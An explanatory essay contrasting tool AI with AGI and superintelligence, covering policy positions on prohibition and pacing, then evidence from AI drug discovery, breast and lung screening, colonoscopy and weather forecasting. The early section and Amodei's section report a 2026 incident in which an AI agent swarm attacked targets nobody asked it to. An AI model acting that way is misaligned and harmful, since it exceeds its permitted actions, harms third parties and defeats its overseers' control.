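# Tool AI versus AGI and superintelligence: the benefits claimed for each and the risk of catastrophe

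## Tool AI, AGI and superintelligence, and the positions on which to build

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that stays under human control, either because it lacks at least one of three properties (high autonomy, high generality and superhuman capability) or because its makers have put strict limits on them. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is tool AI, and so is a chatbot that only answers questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual tasks and can act autonomously. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds all humans at essentially all of those tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are openly trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Some people hope that such systems would cure most diseases within years, while others fear that they would take control of the future from humans or kill everyone. A good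 deal of the disagreement is over how much of the benefit tool AI could provide on its own.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its instructions as they would for ordinary software. They choose a score that measures how well the system performs some task, then repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside it (its weights) to improve the score. Training on a single task, or a small family of tasks, produces narrow AI, such as image recognition, chess programs, or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Narrow AI is often superhuman. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do it better.

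General models are trained by the same procedure on a much broader task. A large language model learns to predict text, and since text contains the products of many kinds of intellectual work, predicting it well requires some ability at all of them. Developers therefore cannot list in advance everything a general model will be able to do, whereas a chess program will only play chess, even if it finds moves that no grandmaster would expect.

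How much a system does by itself is a separate matter. Many systems only supply information for the user to act on. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and takes the actions itself, with varying degrees of supervision.

AGI has no agreed definition. It is usually described as "human-level AI", but people differ enormously at any given task, and an AI system can be far better than people at one task and well below them at another. According to reports of leaked documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, instead defines AGI as AI that is high in three properties at once: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In March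 2025, Aguirre thought only humans had this combination.

Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that performs at or above top expert level on roughly every intellectual task, which no single person does. Other people use the term AGI for AI that matches skilled humans without beating the best of them. Superintelligence is more capable still. Aguirre suggests picturing it, at a bare minimum, as many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed.

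Tool AI is any AI outside the overlap. The table shows where four systems fall in this scheme. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | Low: it chooses moves in a game | Very low | Superhuman at Go |
| A small chatbot | Low: it answers when someone asks | Fairly high | Low |
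| A driverless car | High, on the road | Low | At least that of a human driver |
| A 2026 frontier model working as an agent | High | High | Above experts in some fields, below them in others |

AlphaGo and the small language model are Aguirre's examples from *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in his essay *Keep The Future Human*, and he counts both among the least problematic kinds of AI. The driverless car has two of the three properties because it acts by itself and drives well (more safely than people do, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026)). Aguirre expects systems with two of the properties to be more widely useful but also riskier, and to require major efforts to manage. They are still tools, though tools can hurt people, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

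A system can also remain a tool if it is strictly limited. Aguirre would allow quite general and powerful systems on two conditions. People must stay closely involved in the system's operation and make the key decisions themselves, and wherever the system acts autonomously, its makers must guarantee the limits of what it can do by giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He also imagines highly general and capable systems assembled from parts that are nowhere near AGI. Tool AI is therefore much broader than narrow AI, but its most general and powerful forms depend on guarantees that engineers can so far prove only for quite short programs and simple properties. The idea of building AI as a tool predates these systems, and Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in 2012.

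The last row of the table is hard to classify. As of December 2026, the strongest models are general, work as agents, exceed human experts in some fields and increasingly help to build their successors. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended tasks. When frontier agents wrote AI research papers for a test earlier in the year, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Users set these models' tasks and operators can shut them down, which suggests that they are tools. Yet in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, which is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's idea of guaranteed limits. His table of March 2025 gave no existing system as an example of full AGI, and whether that still holds is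 disputed. Loose use of the terms makes the dispute harder to follow. In September 2026, for example, President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", as Sinha recounts in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026).

### Build tools and prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) holds that developers should build AI tools and that governments should forbid superintelligence for now. The best-known expression of this position is its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports development.

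A short preamble contrasts AI tools, which "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", with superintelligence, which many leading companies also aim to build within the coming decade. That aim has raised fears ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom and control to extinction. The preamble doesn't define a tool. FLI's press release describes controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, which sounds close to narrow AI. The two texts also define superintelligence slightly differently. In the preamble, it is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in the press release it is AI that outperforms them at "most" cognitive tasks. The press release sets a lower bar, so a law that used its definition would stop developers earlier.

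FLI launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's news report *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The organiser's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), announces the launch as happening "today" but gives a publication date of 27 March 2026, so the launch date is easy to get wrong.

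The signatories are unusually varied. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, from the American right, also signed, along with Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Steve Wozniak of Apple, several religious leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates; the total later reached 71,390.

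These people agree on the two conditions but do not all agree on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio commented on how "to safely advance toward superintelligence" and mentioned the global problems that such advances could help to solve. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Russell thought the proposal was not really a ban. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes him describing it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

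In a poll of Americans that FLI published alongside the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%, but disliking unregulated development is not quite the same as opposing a race. In March 2026 a coalition that again included Bengio, Richard Branson and Rice repeated the Statement's two conditions in a broader set of demands, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

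The Statement covers only superintelligence, but Aguirre would also keep developers from building full AGI, mainly through legal and technical limits on computing power. He thinks humanity would "lose surprisingly little". In medicine, for example, powerful tools would let biologists and chemists work much faster without a "digital genius" to replace them. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that a rushed mistake could be permanent, while people can wait for any great benefit that only AGI can bring until AGI is safe to build, and "almost everyone" will still be there to enjoy it.

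### Build towards very powerful AI at a controlled pace

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to build powerful AI systems, but more slowly than companies are building them now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he repeats his hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, then calls on companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. He says he changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face incident persuaded him that a swarm as badly aligned as the one in that incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.

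When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Next comes coordination among companies in democracies, and then, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments.

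In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. He and FLI differ most clearly on this third reason. FLI's Statement makes scientific consensus on safety a condition for going ahead, while Amodei is going ahead on a judgment that many scientists do not share.

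OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's founder Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's September essay, as Singh reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). It is less clear how much pacing the industry will accept. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. It is short compared with the year or two that he says would matter, though he presents the 14 days as only a first step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician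 Olle Häggström is almost at a loss for words about the offer. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car but proposes to drive slightly slower.

### Count the deaths that delay would cause

Aguirre's "almost everyone" leaves out the people who die while humanity waits. About 170,000 people die every day, and these deaths are central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as opponents often do. He answers the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally warn that everyone dies if nobody builds it. If superintelligence could stop ageing, people now alive might gain so many years that even a high probability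 of catastrophe would often be worth accepting, and his model of life expectancy supports this under many assumptions. The model does not always favour haste, and in many settings the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

Bostrom does not offer this as his overall verdict. He judges the choice only by its effects on people who already exist (a person-affecting view), so he leaves out the future generations whom extinction would prevent. He warns at the start of the forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would have to be weighed before anyone could say which timing is best overall. In the edition on his website, he calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum edition he calls this "plausible", which is easier to defend.

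### Treat AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they do not think this would take drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They think superintelligence, "as usually conceptualized", is incoherent and the wrong thing to argue about. They agree with Aguirre that AI should be a tool, but they mean something different by it. Aguirre defines a tool as a system with particular properties, and he thinks AI will stop being one unless governments intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of even much more advanced AI, and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling it.

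Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) clarifies that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. Their claim is mostly about speed. New methods change society only after companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around those products. In 2026, Narayanan still expected this to take "decades, not months or years", as he told Yascha Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, so that society can absorb accidents and misuse. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, by aggravating harms such as inequality.

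By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, had changed their position somewhat. They expected AI to keep improving quickly and took recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it, but they still thought human and organisational change would set the pace. They also observed that many AI company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics share the assumption that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome every practical obstacle. In their example from medicine, enthusiasts say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and doubters answer that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues think the doubters have identified the right obstacle but should also ask whether drug testing itself could go faster.

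## How narrow AI is used in medicine and what trials have found

Medicine is the usual example of what people could gain from AI without building AGI. The evidence is better there than in most fields because regulators want trials in patients before they approve a drug. A new drug starts from a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then test it in cells and animals. If it seems to work and isn't too toxic, its developers test it in a small group of people for safety (Phase 1), in patients to see whether it seems to help (Phase 2), and in hundreds or thousands of patients to confirm that it does (Phase 3). The process can take 10 to 15 years, and nearly nine in ten drugs fail in trials, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Drug companies now use narrow AI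 at every step, and hospitals use it to diagnose patients.

### Choosing a target

The first step in developing a drug, choosing its target, may be the hardest. For many diseases, scientists still don't know which proteins are responsible. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug developer Insitro, likens a target to a lock and a drug to the key that fits it. Chemists can now cut better keys with the help of AI, but a poor fit is seldom why a drug fails in trials. Usually the drug binds as intended and the target turns out to be the wrong one, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*.

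Software for choosing drug targets ranks proteins. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI throughout its drug research, looked for a target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars and stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* recounts that the company trained its models on data from patients, such as their genes and the chemicals in their bodies, and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. In one exercise, the researchers trained a model to predict the targets of interest using only data from before a certain date. They then filtered the ranking for proteins that a small molecule could probably block and that other companies had not claimed. A protein called TNIK ranked highest among the kinases,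 a large family of enzymes that switch other proteins on and off.

A model can do well on this kind of exercise by predicting what researchers will become interested in, but only trials in patients can settle whether the protein drives the disease. There is also a risk that AI will mostly produce more drugs for well-known targets. Bruce Booth, an investor in computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 drug programmes aimed at each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse.

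### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure

Once researchers have a target protein, knowing its shape helps, because a drug usually has to fit into a pocket on the protein's surface. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds. Working out one structure by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

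The program takes the protein's amino-acid sequence and searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. It lines them up in a table so that each column holds the amino acids found at one position. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation at the other. Columns that tend to change together therefore probably represent positions that are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. The program can also use the known structures of similar proteins as templates.

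The network then works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, which gradually comes to represent where the two positions lie relative to each other. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 successive blocks of the network. Patterns in the sequences suggest which pairs are close, and the current estimates for the pairs change how much weight the network gives to different patterns. The network also adjusts the entry for each pair using the entries that link both positions to a third, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

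Another part of the network converts the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and rotate freely. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves them over eight rounds until they form a folded chain. It also predicts the angles of the side chains that stick out from it. The program then runs the result through the whole network three more times to refine it.

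AlphaFold outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens, which software can add afterwards, and two kinds of confidence score. The first rates each amino acid from 0 to 100, estimating how well the predicted structure around it would match an experiment. DeepMind treats a score above 90 as very high confidence. Below 50, the predicted shape is unreliable, and that stretch of the protein often has no fixed shape. The second score estimates how far one part of the protein may be out of place relative to another. It matters for proteins made of several compact regions, because AlphaFold may get the shape of each region right but their arrangement wrong.

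DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. In 2020 it entered the network in a blind competition to predict protein structures that were not yet public from the proteins' sequences. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant. A free database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

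AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It usually gives a single shape for a protein that switches between several. It is also poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein's structure, and many inherited diseases come from such mutations. Its predictions leave out everything that isn't protein, including any drug molecule in the protein's binding pocket.

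AlphaFold 3, from 2024, fills that last gap by predicting how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. It starts from a random cloud of atoms instead of moving rigid pieces, and removes the randomness step by step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. On a standard test it placed about three-quarters of small molecules correctly, compared with about half for a conventional program that was given the protein's true structure. The new method sometimes produces neat-looking structure in regions that have none, a fault that is new to AlphaFold 3. It also occasionally makes atoms overlap or builds the mirror image of a molecule. Boltz-2, released in 2025 by researchers at MIT and the company Recursion, also estimates how strongly a molecule will bind, which AlphaFold 3 does not predict. Other successors work in reverse and design new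 proteins with a desired shape, which is useful for medicines but could also help someone design a toxin.

Experiments have repeatedly confirmed AlphaFold's accuracy, but its benefit to patients is much harder to measure. This is because a protein's structure is only one of many inputs to drug development, and researchers can't tell from it whether blocking the protein would help anyone. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created to turn this work into medicines, raised $5 billion in late 2026 before it had tested a drug in a person.

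### Designing a molecule and checking it for harm

Chemists traditionally test large collections of existing molecules against a target and then modify the promising ones. Generative models propose new molecules instead. For TNIK, Insilico's researchers started from the structure of a part of the protein called the hinge. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, which covers drugs for lung fibrosis, their software generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with one amino acid there, and the design included a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby. Chemists make the best candidates, test them and use the results to improve the next batch. Novo Nordisk told Ya Libnan that AI had cut the number of these rounds from about eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four. Together, those cuts would shorten the work from more than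 a year to about 12 weeks.

Other models predict toxicity. Developers train them on compounds with known effects on, for example, liver cells or heart rhythm, and use the predictions to discard dangerous molecules before anyone makes them. Current AI models have difficulty predicting "off-target" safety problems, in which a drug has unintended effects elsewhere in the body, according to a McKinsey consultant quoted by Rawat in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. These problems cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of drug development. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex, had an even more discouraging experience with AI. His company used roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none came up with a working drug.

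AI can also shorten the trials themselves. Sanofi reports that an AI-enabled analysis of early biological data let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, saving at least a year. Bristol Myers Squibb runs simulations on its trial data to decide which molecules to advance. Several of the largest drugmakers say AI cuts the time spent on early development by up to half. These are the companies' own accounts, and nearly all of them concern time saved. The number of AI-enabled drugs in trials has not yet risen sharply. Researchers counted 129 in clinical testing in March 2026, up from around 117 eight months earlier, and most were still at an early stage.

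### Rentosertib, from target to patients

Insilico's TNIK drug, rentosertib, is the best test so far of whether AI can find both a new target and a molecule that works on it. Ren and colleagues report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to choosing a candidate drug. Their Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug's safety acceptable.

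The next trial was a Phase 2a study of 71 patients with IPF in China. The investigators randomly assigned 17 patients to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day. Patients kept taking their usual medication, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. Treatment lasted 12 weeks.

The trial mainly tested safety, and the results were acceptable but not perfect. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that 72% to 83% of patients in each rentosertib group had an adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Serious adverse events affected seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose and three of the 17 on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment.

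The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as IPF gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml, so the drug may help a great deal or hardly at all. Data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, though patients on the highest dose reported that their coughing improved. Breathing capacity matters to people with IPF, so these results are evidence about health, but they come from 35 people over three months and cannot show whether the drug extends life.

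A larger trial is under way to find out. Insilico gave the first Phase 3 patient the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 centres in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). In the tracker, a lead investigator estimates that approval will take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well. Four years looks more realistic than three, because the main results are expected in October 2029, just over three years after the start, according to the trial registry, and regulators would still have to review them. Insilico's own schedule puts approval in September 2030, according to Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

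Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so even on this schedule the drug would take almost 11 years to reach patients, near the fast end of the ordinary range. AI greatly shortened the early work, which took about a year and a half. After that, the drug needs the same trials as any other, so "you're moving with the speed of traffic", as the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters.

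### How AI-discovered drugs fare in trials

Speed would matter less if AI could pick drugs that are more likely to work. The most quoted evidence comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which analysed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials, as ProMarket describes. PitchBook, a financial data company, has similarly analysed biotech companies built around AI, as covered in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, which covers the first half of 2026, gives a slightly higher Phase 2 figure. The table compares these numbers with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) approximate figures for all drugs.

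| Figures from | Phase 1 success, AI | Phase 1 success, all drugs | Phase 2 success, AI | Phase 2 success, all drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCG, in ProMarket | 80–90% | About 50% | About 40% | About 40% |
| PitchBook, in BioSpace | 80–90% | 40–65% | 40% | 29% |
| PYMNTS | Not given | Not given | 45% | 29% |
| FDA, in AIAIAI.FYI | Not given | About 70% | Not given | About 33% |

AI-discovered drugs do better in Phase 1 on all of these comparisons, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the figure used for ordinary drugs. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, so a high pass rate suggests that AI helps companies choose molecules that people can tolerate. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether a drug works. BCG and PitchBook both report a 40% Phase 2 pass rate for AI-discovered drugs, but only PitchBook finds an advantage, because it uses an industry average of 29% while BCG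 uses one of 40%.

There have been too few trials to decide between them. PitchBook noted that AI-focused companies had completed just ten clinical trials. If 40% means four successes out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which includes every average in the table. Too few of these drugs have reached Phase 3 to calculate a success rate for it yet.

Even the Phase 1 advantage would be valuable if it lasted. If AI raised Phase 1 success from 50% to 85% and changed nothing afterwards, a drug entering trials would be 1.7 times as likely to win approval, raising the average from about 8% to roughly 14%. This assumes that the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 are as likely to work as the others, which may be too optimistic. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, hopes for 12% within a decade, which would still mean that about seven in eight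 drugs fail.

According to the anonymous website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved an AI-discovered drug as of the last check on 25 November 2026. Some candidates have already failed, including a drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

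Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, is the closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in the first quarter of 2027. Takeda (2026) announced that in two Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo and about 30% on an existing pill, apremilast. Serious adverse events were more common on zasocitinib (3.0%) than on placebo (under 1%) or apremilast (1.5%). These trials give much stronger evidence of benefit to patients than anyone has for rentosertib, but how much credit AI deserves is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule in 2020 by combining machine learning with software that simulates the physics of molecules, and the drug's target was already well known. Nimbus's head of research has said that he would not call it the first approved AI drug.

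A count of new drugs also leaves out old drugs for which AI has suggested a new use. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Large randomised trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in 2022. Doctors might have tried it anyway, since they were testing many anti-inflammatory drugs at the time. Still, a suggestion from narrow AI led to a treatment that saves lives, and this took only about two years because the drug already existed.

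### Breast screening with AI

Patients are more likely to encounter AI in diagnosis than in a new drug. The FDA has authorised 1,614 AI devices, mostly for radiology. One of the largest randomised trials of such a system is MASAI, which Kristina Lång of Lund University led in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram examination a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI system marking suspicious areas in the images.

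Mammography screening with AI found 338 breast cancers, 29% more than the 262 found without it, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The rate of false alarms was about the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it, and radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

The researchers then waited two years to see how many cancers screening had missed. Cancers that appear between two screenings are often more aggressive than those that screening finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), though press coverage presented it as a 12% reduction. The trial mainly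 checked that AI did not make the rate more than 20% worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed. Fewer of the cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues offer these counts only as description.

It is unclear how much the additional detections help women. The groups were large and randomly chosen, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer. Yet screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the remaining 65 or so would probably have turned up at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. Earlier results from the trial showed that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive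 ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Lång wants to follow the women through further screening rounds, which should help to distinguish the two kinds. MASAI has not shown that AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. Its firmest result is that Swedish radiologists could do much less reading without missing noticeably more cancers, and many Swedish regions have already started to use the method.

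### Faster reports without faster diagnosis, and a possible loss of skill

A trial called LungIMPACT shows that speeding up one step of care may not make care faster for the patient. At five hospital trusts in England, an AI system examined chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. On randomly chosen days, it moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Doctors eventually diagnosed 558 of the patients with lung cancer.

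Radiologists' reports arrived sooner, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. But the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the reordered queue and 46 days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. The researchers also found no significant difference in how advanced the cancers were or how soon treatment began. Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, blames the steps after the report, such as contacting the patient and finding a slot for a scan. National guidance says that a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 scans in the trial met that limit.

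The AI system was available on all days, so the trial tested only the reordering of the queue. The results also suggest that AI might be more useful for catching cancers that radiologists miss. In 53 of the people with cancer, the AI system had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist had reported nothing abnormal, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. Some might have been treated sooner if somebody had acted on the flag, although radiologists would also have to deal with false alarms. The AI system and radiologists disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and experts who reviewed those disagreements found something that needed action in about a quarter of them.

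AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

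The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed, for example in the proportion of women. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a decline, but they may have missed other differences. They did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, and doctors found slightly more cancers afterwards (eight instead of six), though both numbers are tiny. The study therefore gives some reason to worry about doctors' skills, but no direct evidence that patients were harmed.

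Doctors tend to find more adenomas with the AI system switched on. In a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, they found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Yet the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against such systems in 2025, because there was very little evidence on whether they prevent bowel cancer or deaths from it. Results can also be weaker in ordinary practice than in trials. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and stopped using it.

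## What narrow AI delivers outside medicine

It can take years to learn whether a medical tool has helped patients. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and a robotaxi company can count its crashes. Materials science is in between. Researchers can quickly calculate whether a new crystal should be stable, but it takes much longer to find out whether anyone can make it or has a use for it.

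### Weather forecasting

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis, which combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with an earlier short-range forecast. A supercomputer then solves the equations of physics to work out what the atmosphere will do next. Most AI systems replace only this second step and still start from the conventional analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is also trying out a system that forecasts directly from observations (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

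*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) explains how ECMWF built its main AI system. ECMWF trained the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather, using data from 1979 to 2017, and on eight years of more recent analyses. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. Training adjusts its 229 million weights to bring the prediction closer to what happened. To forecast days ahead, the network repeats this step, starting each time from its previous prediction.

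Early AI weather models made a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise the average squared error. A model does this best by predicting the average of everything that might happen. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the average is a weak storm spread across both routes. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* explains that this is why such models blur weather fronts and the centres of storms.

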